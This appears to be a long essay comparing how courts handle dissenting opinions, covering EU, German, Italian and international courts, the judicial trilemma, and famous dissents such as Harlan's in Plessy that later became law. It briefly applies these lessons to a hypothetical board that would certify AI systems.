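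Compromise can make judgments less clear. Pasquino concedes that Italian judgments are sometimes less precise than American ones, and Schermers and Waelbroeck accept that arguments on which the judges cannot agree may disappear from the text. Critics have complained that some judgments of the Court of Justice give only very brief reasons. Azizi responds that clear and complete reasons must make up for the secrecy of the deliberations. But secrecy also encourages compromise, and such reasons are harder to write when the text has to satisfy judges who disagree.

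Suppose the nine members of the certifying board had to issue a single ruling. The member who doubted the containment might persuade the others to require an outside test before anyone switched the system on, which would probably protect the public better than a dissent. Or the board might agree on the phrase "adequate containment", with each member understanding it differently. The majority would already have its seven votes, so it would have to make concessions only by a custom of seeking consensus, and outsiders could not check whether the board had followed that custom.

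### The Advocate General

The EU does publish one individual legal opinion in important cases. When a case before the Court of Justice raises a new point of law, an Advocate General, an independent officer of the Court, recommends how to decide it and explains why. The opinion comes after the hearing and before the judges finish deliberating, and it does not bind them. Azizi thinks that comparing the opinion with the later judgment can clarify obscure passages in the judgment, and he cites commentators who see the opinion as making up for the lack of dissents.

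An Advocate General's opinion is not a dissent, though, because its author has no vote and takes no part in the deliberations. If the judges follow the recommendation, the opinion supports the result. If they reject it, readers have a fully argued alternative, but they do not learn whether any judge agreed with it. The Advocate General also cannot answer the Court's reasons, because the opinion comes before the judgment. According to Rasmussen and Rasmussen, an internal rule of conduct prevents Advocates General from publicly discussing cases in which the Court rejected their advice.

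In one respect, the Advocate General's opinion is better than an American dissent. The Court's judges have the opinion while they can still act on its argument, whereas an American dissent often arrives after colleagues have joined the majority's draft.

### Complaints from inside the tradition

Some of the strongest critics of secrecy worked under it. Sabino Cassese, a member of Italy's Constitutional Court for nine years, published a diary of his time there in 2015. Melis (2015), reviewing it, says that Cassese fought the secrecy rule throughout his term and always lost. The diary has at least ten entries under the heading "Dissenting opinion". Giorgi (2015), in *Presentazione al volume di Sabino Cassese, Dentro la Corte*, notes that Cassese also regretted the lack of a historical archive, and asks whether anyone can properly study the court without dissenting opinions or an archive. In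 France, researchers get access to the records after a generation.

Another former judge, Nicolò Zanon, went further. In 2024, the year after he left the court, he published a book setting out the dissents he had not been able to issue in ten cases, nine of which concern the court's rulings. Zanon accepts that the majority's decision remains the law, but thinks a dissent shows that the court could have decided differently and might do so in the future. The book makes the losing arguments public, but too late for the majority to answer them in its judgments.

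Mazzarolli sees a contradiction in the court's recent openness. Since 2020 its rules have allowed it to receive written opinions from non-profit groups and to hear outside experts, and its judgments report their views. But readers never see the individual opinions of the court's own members, who are experts in constitutional law.

Valerio Onida, a former president of the court, unsuccessfully proposed publishing dissents without names. Pasquino is sympathetic because he thinks readers should care about arguments, not who made them. Schermers and Waelbroeck oppose such halfway measures because they think many of the objections to signed dissents also apply to anonymous ones, and that the benefits would be minimal. But anonymity would address at least some of the worry about reappointment, provided outsiders could not guess the author, though it would not help a court that wants to hide that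 it was divided.

Rasmussen and Rasmussen want to abolish the EU-level ban on dissents, which dates from the first European court in 1952, but keep deliberations secret. They argue that the ban lets a majority make far-reaching political choices on weak reasoning without anyone inside the court exposing the weakness. Perju (2009), in *Reason and Authority in the ECJ*, also recommends separate opinions. Rodin (2015) notes that the Court cannot make this change by itself.

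The Rasmussens admit that they are extrapolating from "thin layers of circumstantial evidence", and blame the Court's secrecy for the lack of better evidence. This is a fair complaint, but their opponents have the same problem. Azizi's account of judges loyally improving judgments they voted against comes from long experience, but outsiders cannot check it.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about when a court is established enough to reveal disagreement among its judges. Hjalte Rasmussen had accepted in 2009 that the ban served a legitimate purpose when the Communities were founded. Azizi does not defend secrecy as a permanent principle, but he thinks EU law is still consolidating and wants to keep the rule for at least "the next decades".

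### Germany changes its rule

Germany is the best test of these arguments, because its Federal Constitutional Court has worked under both rules. Some of the court's designers wanted it to publish dissents from the start, but they lost to others who worried that dissents would weaken the authority of a new institution. A second attempt to allow published dissents failed in 1960. In its first years the court did not even print the names of the judges who took part in a decision.

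The change began with the *Spiegel* case. Police had searched the offices of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* in 1962 after it published an article on the state of the West German army, and the publisher complained that the search violated the freedom of the press. In 1966 the judges divided four to four, so the complaint failed. Since neither view had a majority, a single set of reasons would have misrepresented the court, so the judges published both sets in the judgment. They did not name the judges on each side, according to the editors who collected Grimm's remarks.

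The court then began to disclose the vote in some other cases. In 1968 a national congress of the legal professions voted heavily for allowing dissents in courts of last resort, after a day of debate led by Konrad Zweigert, a former constitutional judge. The judges of Germany's five other supreme courts voted 158 to 65 against. An Act of 21 December 1970 allowed members of the Constitutional Court to attach a separate opinion to a decision and allowed the court to disclose the vote. It left the rules for the ordinary courts unchanged, in line with the supreme court judges' vote.

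The judges have used the right sparingly. By Pasquino's count, Grimm wrote two dissents in his twelve years, and his predecessor made it a principle never to write one. A judge who wants to dissent must announce it at the end of the deliberation and then has three weeks to write. Grimm says the announcement is unlikely to change the majority's mind by then, although the majority sometimes answers the dissent in its own opinion.

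The habit of seeking agreement seems to have survived. Lübbe-Wolff (2020), another former member of the court, reports in *¿Por qué el Tribunal Constitucional Federal alemán es un tribunal deliberante* that she never saw a debate end until everyone agreed that continuing would not help, and that her colleagues did not dismiss even a single judge's objections. Grimm likewise found that judges who had won a workable compromise were less inclined to dissent. This evidence counts against Azizi's prediction that dissenters would withdraw from the discussion, but it does not refute it, because German judges have long terms and came from a legal culture that already valued agreement. A panel without those conditions might behave differently.

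The reform did not make the court fully transparent either. In *Sondervoten im Kollegialorgan*, Chebout and Valentiner note that most decisions still do not disclose whether the judges were unanimous. Before Grimm joined the court, he believed that it had decided its first abortion case by six votes to two, because two judges had dissented in writing. The files showed that the vote was five to three and that one judge in the minority had chosen not to write a dissent.

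Sometimes the judges in the minority agreed to write nothing if the court disclosed the vote. The court also disclosed some split votes to let the losing party know that some judges had supported its arguments. This reasoning contradicts the theory that losing parties accept a ruling more easily when the court appears united.

Grimm believes that dissents have not damaged the court's reputation in general, though people sometimes used them to question a particular judgment. Roellecke, who thinks separate opinions serve no important purpose, similarly concludes that their effects were neither as bad as opponents feared nor as good as supporters hoped. Azizi recalls that popular media attacked the 1995 ruling against crucifixes in Bavarian classrooms because "only" five of the eight judges had supported it, but Roellecke is sure that the separate opinions did not cause the resistance to that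 ruling. The court had been earning public trust for nearly two decades before the reform, so its experience is a weaker guide for a new institution.

Grimm does see dissents having an effect over time. In his experience, a dissent is particularly likely to become the majority view when the original decision depended on assumptions about the future and the minority's assumptions prove correct. A ruling that an unbuilt machine will be safe would depend on such assumptions.

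### How far the practice has spread

Thierse (2022), in *Lifting the veil of secrecy*, counts 21 EU member states that allow dissenting opinions in at least some courts, usually the highest. Many new constitutional courts in central and eastern Europe copied the German model after 1989 and allowed dissents from the start. Romania's allowed them only after a 2004 law. Bulgaria now goes beyond Germany and requires a judge who votes against a decision to explain why, unless the ballot was secret. Slovenia's court prints the names of the judges who voted against.

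Counting countries makes the change look larger than it is, because many allow dissents only in constitutional cases. Estonia, Greece and Spain are among the exceptions. Even in Germany, only ten of the sixteen state constitutional courts publish signed dissents, and Saxony expressly forbids them.

Thierse examined 1,115 decisions that those ten courts issued between 2009 and 2018, and found no evidence that judges' ideology or career background affected whether they dissented. This is some evidence against Luchaire's fear that published votes will turn judges into party representatives. But the judges on these courts serve part-time and receive little media attention, so they have less to gain from appealing to a political audience than members of a national court do.

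Pūraitė-Andrikienė sees no basis for claiming that the public has less respect for the constitutional courts of Austria, Belgium, France and Italy, which still do not publish dissents, than for courts that do. When Mazzarolli presented Zanon's book in Venice in October 2025, he supported dissenting opinions but expected that Italy would probably never introduce them.

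## Separate opinions at international courts

International courts could not simply adopt one national practice, because some of their judges, such as the British, expect to be able to sign a dissent, while others, such as the French, expect never to mention one. The court that set the pattern in the early 1920s combined the two traditions by deliberating in secret and issuing one judgment in its own name, but allowing judges who disagreed to attach signed opinions.

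### A bargain from 1920

In 1920 the League of Nations asked ten jurists to draft a statute for a Permanent Court of International Justice. Only two, the American Elihu Root and the British judge Lord Phillimore, came from common-law countries. The committee's draft leaned towards continental practice, letting dissenting judges have the judgment mention that they disagreed, but not why. The League's Council then rewrote the clause to let dissenting judges give their reasons.

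Continental lawyers had reasons to accept separate opinions internationally that did not apply at home. A court for the whole world has no shared legal tradition to represent, and it can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. According to *The collective drafting of a decision of the court*, international jurists believed from the start that the Court's working methods should reflect its universal character and that every judge should be able to take part in forming the decision. Separate opinions allowed a judge who could not accept reasoning from another legal tradition to at least record a different argument.

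Dunoff and Pollack (2022), in *The Road Not Taken*, a comparison of three international courts, note that by 1922 the Permanent Court had extended the right to give a separate opinion to advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions, although the statute gave no clear basis for this. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) replaced the Permanent Court after the Second World War. Article 57 of its Statute keeps the clause but gives the right to "any judge" instead of "dissenting judges", so it plainly covers judges who accept the result for other reasons.

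The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) has almost the same clause. The European Court of Human Rights, which sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against European states, applies it to judgments but not to decisions on whether to admit a complaint. Its judges can dissent jointly, as the Court's President, Luzius Wildhaber, and four colleagues did in 2005 when twelve judges ruled against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. They can also state that they dissent without giving reasons, which is all that the committee of 1920 would have allowed.

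International courts can publish separate opinions while keeping their deliberations secret. The rules of the European Court of Human Rights require this secrecy in the same words as the statute of the EU's Court of Justice. The EU court conceals even its vote counts, but the human rights court's judges think the wording allows them to publish votes, names and opinions. Judges at the International Court of Justice interpret a similar rule the same way.

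### From Note to final vote at the ICJ

The ICJ has fifteen judges. A state with no national among them may appoint a judge for its own case, which makes some observers suspicious of dissents in that state's favour. *The internal working practice of the International Court of Justice*, a speech Shi (2005) gave as the Court's President, describes how the judges reach a decision.

Soon after the hearing, the President gives the other judges a list of the questions he thinks they need to decide. They may amend the list but usually don't discuss the answers yet. Each judge then withdraws for up to several weeks to write a Note, a full statement of his or her preliminary view of the case. Some Notes are more than a hundred pages long. When Shi spoke, the judges had no personal law clerks and shared a pool of five.

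The Court's staff translate the Notes so that each is available in English and French, then distribute them all at the same time. Each judge therefore has to take a position before reading anyone else's. Judges still talk informally in the meantime, so the Notes are not wholly independent, but they give the Court a written record of what each member thought before the group discussion began.

After a week or two of reading one another's Notes, the judges meet and present their views in turn, from the most junior to the President. (The US Supreme Court's conference runs in the opposite order.) Some judges have already changed their minds because of the Notes. Questions and comments follow each presentation. At the end, the President summarises the points on which a majority seems to agree, which serves as a provisional vote without a formal ballot.

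The Court then elects a drafting committee by secret ballot. The President usually proposes two members of the majority, after asking whom the other judges would accept, and serves as the third member if he is also in the majority. If he is not, the Vice-President takes the place, or another elected judge if the Vice-President is in the minority too. ICJ judges therefore do not have to draft a ruling they opposed, as a reporting judge in Luxembourg may have to.

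The committee circulates a preliminary draft, considers amendments from the other judges, and brings a revised text to the full Court for a first reading. Shi says the committee tries to accommodate the minority on the less contentious points. He adds that judges who agree on the outcome of a case often disagree about how to reach it, which helps explain why a court like this needs concurring opinions as well as dissents.

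Under the Court's 1976 resolution on its internal judicial practice, a judge who wants to write an individual opinion must show it to the other judges after the first reading, within a time limit. The committee can then revise the judgment before a second reading. Judges may also revise their individual opinions, but only to respond to changes in the judgment. After the second reading, the judges cast their final votes, again starting with the most junior, and none may abstain.

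The ICJ calls an opinion "dissenting" if it rejects the result and "separate" if it accepts the result for different reasons. A judge can also attach a declaration, which may simply record agreement or disagreement. Since 1978 the judgment has named the judges in the majority, so readers can still identify a dissenter who writes nothing, unlike the silent dissenter in Germany's first abortion case.

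Scalia complained that his colleagues joined the majority's draft before they had seen the dissent. The ICJ's timetable largely avoids this problem because judges can read every individual opinion before they cast a binding vote. But by then the majority has chosen a committee and discussed its draft in detail, so a dissent seems more likely to change some of the reasoning than the result.

Judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea first discuss each issue in turn. The President may then try to establish the majority view, or the Tribunal can ask every judge for a brief note with a "tentative opinion" and resume the discussion once everyone has read the notes. A panel that wanted to know what its experts believed before they influenced each other would do better to follow the ICJ and collect the notes first.

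### Anonymous opinions at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) tried to separate a dissenting argument from its author. Its Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Three of the body's seven members heard each appeal and tried to reach a consensus. If one of them disagreed, WTO rules required any individual opinion in the report to be anonymous.

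Members of the WTO's Appellate Body served four-year terms and could be reappointed once, but any WTO member state could block the reappointment. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, publicly citing four cases he had helped decide. Individual members' opinions were anonymous, but the United States still held Chang answerable for rulings he had issued jointly with two others.

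Jennifer Hillman, an American who left the Appellate Body in 2011, describes her experience in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*. The trade press reported at the time that US trade officials hoped her successor would be "more willing to boldly defend U.S. interests". Observers also said the officials thought she had not dissented aggressively enough in cases about trade remedies, such as extra duties on imports. Hillman replies that only one of her cases directly challenged American practice in this area, and that the Appellate Body upheld the American measure, a restriction on tyres from China. She has an obvious interest in the story, but it shows how a government might want dissents, even unsigned ones, as proof of loyalty.

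The small panels further weakened anonymity. A dissent had only three possible authors, and one might come from a country with a known position, so governments could often guess who had dissented. The United States kept blocking appointments, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals.

### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff, a law professor, and Mark Pollack, a political scientist, proposed the judicial trilemma in 2017, drawing on the Appellate Body and three other courts. They argued that a court can maximise at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. They define independence as judges' freedom to decide on the facts and the law without outside influence. Accountability, in their sense, means that judges need reappointment or re-election to stay in office, and transparency means that outsiders can tell how each judge voted.

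To punish a judge for a vote, a government needs to know how the judge voted and to have some power over the judge's future. It has both when a court publishes individual votes and allows reappointment. Secret votes keep the government from knowing whom to punish, and a ban on reappointment removes its most direct means of punishment.

| Court | Term of office | Individual positions | What the design sacrifices |
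|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Public and signed | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public and signed | Some independence |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous | Transparency |

Dunoff and Pollack claim only that renewable terms and public votes together create a systemic threat to judicial independence, which the judges recognise and try to counter. The ICJ's place in the table therefore does not mean that its judges vote as their governments wish. A candidate for the ICJ who lacks the active support of his or her own government is very unlikely to win a seat, so a judge who wants another term has reason to care what that government thinks. The threat depends on judges wanting to stay in office,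 and frequent reappointments at international courts suggest that many do.

The evidence came largely from interviews between 2012 and 2016 with thirteen serving judges, six former judges and court officials. The researchers first asked open questions about dissent and then more specific ones. They also used treaties, drafting records and judges' published writings. They did not claim that their interview sample was representative.

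Interviews are a weak way to find out whether judges bend to pressure. Most of the judges interviewed would not concede that re-election was on their minds, but they would probably have said so whether or not it was true. A few were more open, including an anonymous former President of the ICJ. Hillman cites a 2007 meeting of sixteen judges from eleven international courts, who believed that most international judges do not change their conduct to keep their seats, but that the threat to independence, or at least to its appearance, was "too great to be ignored". The interviews are therefore better evidence that judges see a danger than of how often it affects their votes.

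### What the critics added

*AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*, published replies to the trilemma in 2017. Hillman agreed that independence should come first but questioned how the theory measures the other two values.

The theory gives a court with renewable terms a high score for accountability, but she asks whom its judges are accountable to. It matters whether one government controls the renewal or many do. An Appellate Body member did not need a new nomination from home, but had to worry about every powerful trading state. Candidates for reappointment at the EU's Court of Justice must also satisfy a panel that reviews their suitability and has given some of them negative opinions. In her view, judges who answer to many states about equally have less to fear from any one of them. This argument is weaker where reappointment requires everyone's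 consent, as in the Chang case, when a single objector was enough to block it.

Hillman also thinks that a court that regularly publishes anonymous dissents should count as transparent, because the arguments should stand on their own. Whether she is right depends on what readers need. A lawyer looking for an alternative reading of a treaty doesn't need the author's name, but a government trying to reward or punish a judge does, as does a citizen checking whether the judge is consistent.

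She adds that a second term should be less attractive after nine years than after four. Appellate Body members needed considerable time to become good at the job and to build the relationships on which the body's consensus depended, so they had strong reasons to want to stay.

In *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma*, Helen Keller, then a judge in Strasbourg, and Severin Meier accept the logic of the trilemma but object to its definition of independence. They point out that independence is necessary for impartiality but does not guarantee it, because a judge whom nobody can pressure may still see the law through his or her own ideology. They also note that some outside influence, such as a lawyer's good argument, is proper, and would define independence as freedom from *improper* influence.

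Keller and Meier also think single terms leave judges more exposed than the theory suggests. A Strasbourg judge's immunity covers official acts, so the authorities at home could intimidate the judge by prosecuting them for something else during a visit. Some former judges have come under pressure because of their work on the Court. In 2013 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, called for judges and their families to have diplomatic immunity for life. Keller and Meier support this in principle, but not for offences that plainly have nothing to do with retaliation.

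Other critics thought the theory left out too much politics. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* reports that Gleider Hernández thought the theory's choice of three values was selective and drew attention away from the issues that preoccupy each court, such as European integration in Luxembourg and trade liberalisation at the WTO. The introduction presents Mauricio Guim's reply, which applies the trilemma to Latin American courts, as a practical example of why context matters.

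Some Latin American courts don't fit the theory well. Ecuador gave its Supreme Court justices life tenure, but politicians appointed or dissolved three Supreme Courts between 1998 and 2005. A government that cannot wait for a troublesome judge's term to end may remove the whole court. Judges on Costa Rica's constitutional chamber serve renewable eight-year terms and their votes are public, yet the chamber is one of the most independent courts in the region. Its judges stay on automatically unless the legislature votes against them, and no single party has had enough votes to do so.

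Secrecy can also fail to protect judges. In the 1990s, Peru kept the names of judges in terrorism trials secret to protect them from reprisals. The armed group Shining Path responded by attacking judges and prosecutors generally, and insiders began leaking the judges' names to protect themselves. Published dissents can mislead readers. Three judges who challenged their dismissal before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that between 2000 and 2004, judges across Venezuela systematically dissented from important rulings against the government to signal their loyalty to President Hugo Chávez. Readers of these dissents would have learned how the judges voted, but not what they thought about the law.

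These cases do not overturn the trilemma. The Venezuelan judges behaved much as it predicts when the government can see how each judge votes and controls their jobs. But Ecuador shows that long terms protect judges only while the government respects those terms, and Costa Rica shows that renewable terms may be tolerable if no single faction can refuse renewal.

### One long term

In their later study, Dunoff and Pollack compared the ICJ with the two European courts and concluded that the effect of dissent on independence depends on the length and renewability of judges' terms. A signed dissent therefore threatens a judge's independence only when someone who dislikes it will soon decide whether the judge keeps the job. Dunoff and Pollack also questioned common claims about legitimacy and about dissents becoming majority law.

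Three courts are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. For example, individuals bring most of the cases in Strasbourg, while only states can be parties to disputes at the ICJ. But the history of the Strasbourg court supports the same conclusion. Its judges have always been able to publish dissents, while their terms have changed. They served renewable nine-year terms until 1998, then renewable six-year terms until 2010, when a single nine-year term was introduced. Judges had pressed for non-renewable terms to protect their independence, and governments took decades to agree.

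Germany made both changes in a 1970 Act that allowed dissents and gave constitutional judges a single twelve-year term. During the negotiations that created the first European court in 1951, the Belgian delegate Fernand Muûls warned that short renewable terms would make judges dependent on ministers, and he unsuccessfully proposed nine-year terms. The negotiators also rejected a Dutch suggestion to allow dissents. The French delegate who drafted the court's statute later described the Advocate General as a sort of compensation for that ban.

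Signed dissents are therefore safest on any expert panel when members serve one long, non-renewable term. The length matters because a member on a two-year term would barely have time to learn the job and would soon be looking for another.

Such a panel would have to be held accountable in some other way. Hillman suggests combining longer, single terms at the Appellate Body with better ways for member states to correct it, such as issuing their own authoritative interpretations of WTO law. The equivalent for a certifying board would be the power to review or suspend its rulings without dismissing the members who made them.

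A long term would suit such a board less than it suits a court. Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of treaties, so a specialist appointed for twelve years might rely on outdated expertise for most of that time. Staggered appointments would bring in newer knowledge without making anyone's term renewable. Members might also hope to work for an AI developer afterwards, in which case a company applying for permission could influence them more than the government that appointed them. Banning members from such jobs for some years after they leave would address this more directly than a longer term, but it would probably deter some good candidates.

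If governments insisted on short, renewable terms, the trilemma would be a reason to keep members' individual positions secret or at least anonymous. The author of an unsigned opinion would be harder to identify on a panel of nine than on a panel of three. But many AI researchers have already said in public what they think about superintelligence, so an unsigned opinion warning that tests cannot reveal an AI's concealed aims might still have only one plausible author.

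## How dissents became majority law, and how often

A judge who signs a dissent can lose a second term over it, so it matters whether dissents achieve what their defenders promise. The best-known promise is that dissents later become law. The New Jersey State Bar Foundation (2025) quotes Ginsburg describing "dissents becoming the law of the land" as an American tradition, and Hughes expressed the same hope in his appeal to a future day. Famous examples prove that this sometimes happens, but not how often, or whether the dissent contributed to the change.

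### Seven dissents that prevailed

Lawyers regularly cite the seven dissents below as examples of rejected arguments that later became law. The table gives the original vote, the decision or statute that changed the law, and whether that later decision cited the dissent.

| Dissent | Vote | What changed the law | Gap | Dissent cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlan in *Plessy* (1896) | 7–1 | *Brown* (1954), 9–0 | 58 years | No |
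| Stone in *Gobitis* (1940) | 8–1 | *Barnette* (1943), 6–3 | 3 years | Yes |
| Atkin in *Liversidge* (1941) | 4–1 | Remarks in *Rossminster* (1979) | 38 years | Yes |
| Black in *Betts* (1942) | 6–3 | *Gideon* (1963), 9–0 | 21 years | No |
| Denning in *Candler* (1951) | 2–1 | *Hedley Byrne* (1963), 5–0 | About 12 years | Yes |
| White and Rehnquist in *Roe* (1973) | 7–2 | *Dobbs* (2022), 5–4 on overruling | 49 years | Yes |
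| Ginsburg in *Ledbetter* (2007) | 5–4 | Act of Congress (2009) | Under 2 years | Yes, in Congress |

These dissents became law in different ways. In some cases new judges joined the court, in others experience discredited the original ruling, and sometimes a higher court or a legislature intervened. Most cases involve more than one of these causes.

### When the judges change

In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), eight Justices allowed a school to expel two children, both Jehovah's Witnesses, for refusing to salute the American flag. Justice Harlan Stone dissented alone. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Court held 6 to 3 that schools could not compel the salute. Two of the six, Robert Jackson and Wiley Rutledge, had joined the Court since *Gobitis*. Three others, Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy, had voted against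 the children the first time. In 1942, while dissenting in another case about Jehovah's Witnesses, they said they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong.

Their announcement mattered even before the Supreme Court reconsidered the question. The federal court that first heard *Barnette* would normally have had to follow *Gobitis*, but it noted that four of the seven Justices remaining from that case had publicly called it unsound, and it ruled for the families. It could not have counted those Justices if the Supreme Court had issued only unsigned judgments.

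Jackson's opinion for the Court in *Barnette* quoted Stone only for the point that schools may encourage patriotism by teaching history. Stone had emphasised the children's religious convictions, but Jackson held that the government may not force anyone to profess a belief, whether or not the objection is religious.

The change from *Roe v. Wade* to *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* depended more completely on new appointments. In 1973, seven Justices recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented. In 2022, five Justices overruled *Roe*, three of them appointed by President Donald Trump since 2017. None of the nine from 1973 was still on the Court. The majority said that *Roe* had been badly wrong from the start and quoted White's description of it as an "exercise of raw judicial power". The three dissenters replied that the Court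 had changed course only "because the composition of this Court has changed". Both explanations can be true, since White's argument had been available for 49 years before there were five Justices willing to act on it.

New judges can also reverse a decision quickly. Blaustein and Field (1958), in *"Overruling" Opinions in the Supreme Court*, describe how the Court held by 5 to 3, in *Hepburn v. Griswold*, that Congress could not make creditors accept paper money for certain debts. Supporters of the paper-money laws then filled two vacant seats, and the Court overruled *Hepburn* by 5 to 4 within a few years. Blaustein and Field think this would not have happened then without the two vacancies, although they accept that the first ruling would have caused real hardship to debtors.

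### When experience undermines the ruling

Smith Betts was charged with robbery in Maryland and could not afford a lawyer. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the Supreme Court held that a state had to provide a lawyer only if special circumstances would make the trial unfair without one. Justice Black, joined by Douglas and Murphy, dissented, arguing that a poor defendant should not face a serious criminal charge without a lawyer. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), all nine Justices agreed to overrule *Betts*, and Black wrote the opinion of the Court.

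By then only Black and Douglas remained from the *Betts* Court, so new judges partly explain the change. But the special-circumstances rule had also failed in practice. Justice John Marshall Harlan, a grandson of the *Plessy* dissenter, wrote in a concurrence that he could find no case since 1950 in which the Court had ruled such circumstances absent. Twenty-two states asked the Court to overrule *Betts*, even though the new rule would require states to provide lawyers. Black relied on precedents from before *Betts* and did not cite his own dissent.

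This history fits Grimm's observation about rulings that depend on assumptions about the future. The *Betts* majority assumed judges could reliably pick out the defendants who needed a lawyer, and two decades of appeals showed they could not.

*Brown v. Board of Education* is harder to classify. In his *Plessy* dissent, the elder Harlan had argued from the legal principle that the constitution is "color-blind". Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion in *Brown* does not mention this dissent. Warren relied on the importance public schooling had acquired by 1954 and on psychological research into the harm segregation did to Black children. He wanted an opinion that accused nobody, which may be partly why he did not quote Harlan, who had accused the *Plessy* majority of a disastrous mistake.

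Blaustein and Field point out that Warren even avoided saying that *Brown* overruled *Plessy*. A lawyer could still have argued that "separate but equal" was lawful on trains, the subject of *Plessy*, if not in schools. They date the overruling to *Gayle v. Browder* (1956), a case about segregated buses, which the Court decided in two sentences without saying that it was overruling *Plessy*. In their view, almost every decision on racial discrimination after 1927 had already weakened *Plessy*. Harlan's conclusion therefore became law gradually, and *Brown*, the most important opinion in that process, reached it by a different argument.

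The free-speech opinions of Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis also gained acceptance gradually. In the 1920s the two Justices objected to the Court's broad view of when a state could punish radical speech. According to The New Republic, the Court took nearly four decades to fully adopt the view that Brandeis set out in *Whitney v. California* (1927). That opinion was a concurrence, though scholars have called it the greatest dissent ever written. Blaustein and Field quote Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who conceded in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) that later opinions had "inclined to the Holmes-Brandeis rationale" and cited nine cases as evidence. Yet the Court in *Dennis* upheld the convictions of the leaders of the American Communist Party, which shows that a court can accept a dissent's reasoning without applying it as the dissenter would have.

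### When another court decides

In England, Lord Justice Denning dissented in *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951). Candler had invested £2,000 in a company after its accountants showed him accounts they had prepared carelessly. Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal held that the accountants owed him nothing because he had no contract with them. Denning thought that accountants owe a duty of care to people they know will rely on their figures.

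In 1963, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, approved Denning's dissent in *Candler* and rejected the majority's view. It held that someone who gives careless information can be liable to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. Because the House of Lords did not have to follow the Court of Appeal, it could adopt the dissent without Denning's colleagues changing their minds or retiring.

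Lord Atkin dissented in *Liversidge*, a wartime case decided by the House of Lords. No higher domestic court could overturn the ruling, and until 1966 the House treated its own decisions as binding. Its judges first narrowed the ruling in later cases. Then, in *Rossminster*, a dispute over a raid by tax officers, Lord Diplock wrote that the *Liversidge* majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong" and that Atkin had been right.

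In *Rossminster* and *Hedley Byrne*, the House of Lords accepted principles from earlier dissents, but the people relying on those principles still lost. The Lords upheld the tax raid in *Rossminster*, and the bank in *Hedley Byrne* was not liable because it had given its information "without responsibility". The judges may have found the dissenters' views easier to accept because applying them did not change the result.

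American appeals judges often write dissents for the Supreme Court to read. Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), compared 650 requests for review that the Court granted between its 1986 and 1993 terms with a sample of 705 that it refused. After adjusting for the Court refusing nearly all such requests, they estimated that it took 9.0 per cent of cases with a dissent and 1.7 per cent of those without one. The comparison does not show how much of this difference the dissents caused, because judges may dissent most often in cases that the Court would have wanted to hear anyway, such as those on which courts in different regions disagree.

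International criminal trials provide a more direct test, because the appeal judges rule on the same case. In *The Impact of Separate Opinions on International Criminal Law* (2021), Combs read all 289 separate opinions attached to the final judgments of four tribunals, including those for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. More than a fifth of the trial judges' dissents, but none of their concurring opinions, contained at least one argument that the appeal judges later accepted.

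### When lawmakers and litigants take up the argument

Ginsburg's dissent in *Ledbetter* became law through a statute, without any court overruling the decision. *The Recent Role of Separate Opinions* (2019), from Empirical SCOTUS, a blog of Supreme Court statistics, identifies a passage in the record of Congress that cites her explanation of why pay discrimination often goes unnoticed. The House passed the final bill by 250 votes to 177 in January 2009. The statute restarts the time limit for filing a claim with each discriminatory payment.

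The dissent gave Congress a clear account of the problem, but a bill to fix it also needed votes. The 2007 bill stalled in the Senate in 2008, and the final version passed only after an election enlarged the Democratic majorities and brought in a president who supported it. Lilly Ledbetter never recovered the pay she had lost.

Two of the elder Harlan's other dissents prevailed in different ways. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court ruled the federal income tax unconstitutional, and Harlan warned that losing this revenue could be disastrous in wartime. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2022) reports that his warning impressed a young congressman, and in 1913 a constitutional amendment authorised the tax. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Court struck down a federal law against racial discrimination in transport and public accommodations. According to the same newspaper,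 Harlan offered the then-novel argument that Congress could pass such a law under its power over trade between states. The Court upheld the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on that basis, 81 years after his dissent.

Dissenters can also help future litigants bring a better case. *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority* (Baird and Jacobi, 2009) examines dissents that suggest recasting an issue as a dispute over the division of power between the federal government and the states. Justices who agree about the original issue may disagree about federal power, so the new framing can split the old majority. This route requires a lawyer who reads the dissent and has a suitable client, but it doesn't require new judges or new facts about the world.

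### How often later courts cite dissents

Epstein and colleagues used citations as a rough measure of influence. They drew a random sample of 1,025 published opinions that US federal appeals courts issued between 1989 and 1991. Only 80 of the cases had a dissent. They chose these years so that they could follow each opinion for about twenty years, long enough for it to receive nearly all its citations. They also examined 446 Supreme Court cases from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms. The table shows the average number of later citations to the majority opinion and to the dissents in the same cases.

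| Original case | Later court | Citations to majority | Citations to dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals court | Courts in the same region | 13.2 | 0.14 |
| Appeals court | Appeals courts in other regions | 5.3 | 0.14 |
| Supreme Court, one dissenting opinion | Supreme Court | 7.8 | 0.24 |
| Supreme Court, one dissenting opinion | Appeals courts | 145.0 | 1.54 |
| Supreme Court, two or more dissenting opinions | Supreme Court | 9.9 | 0.53 |

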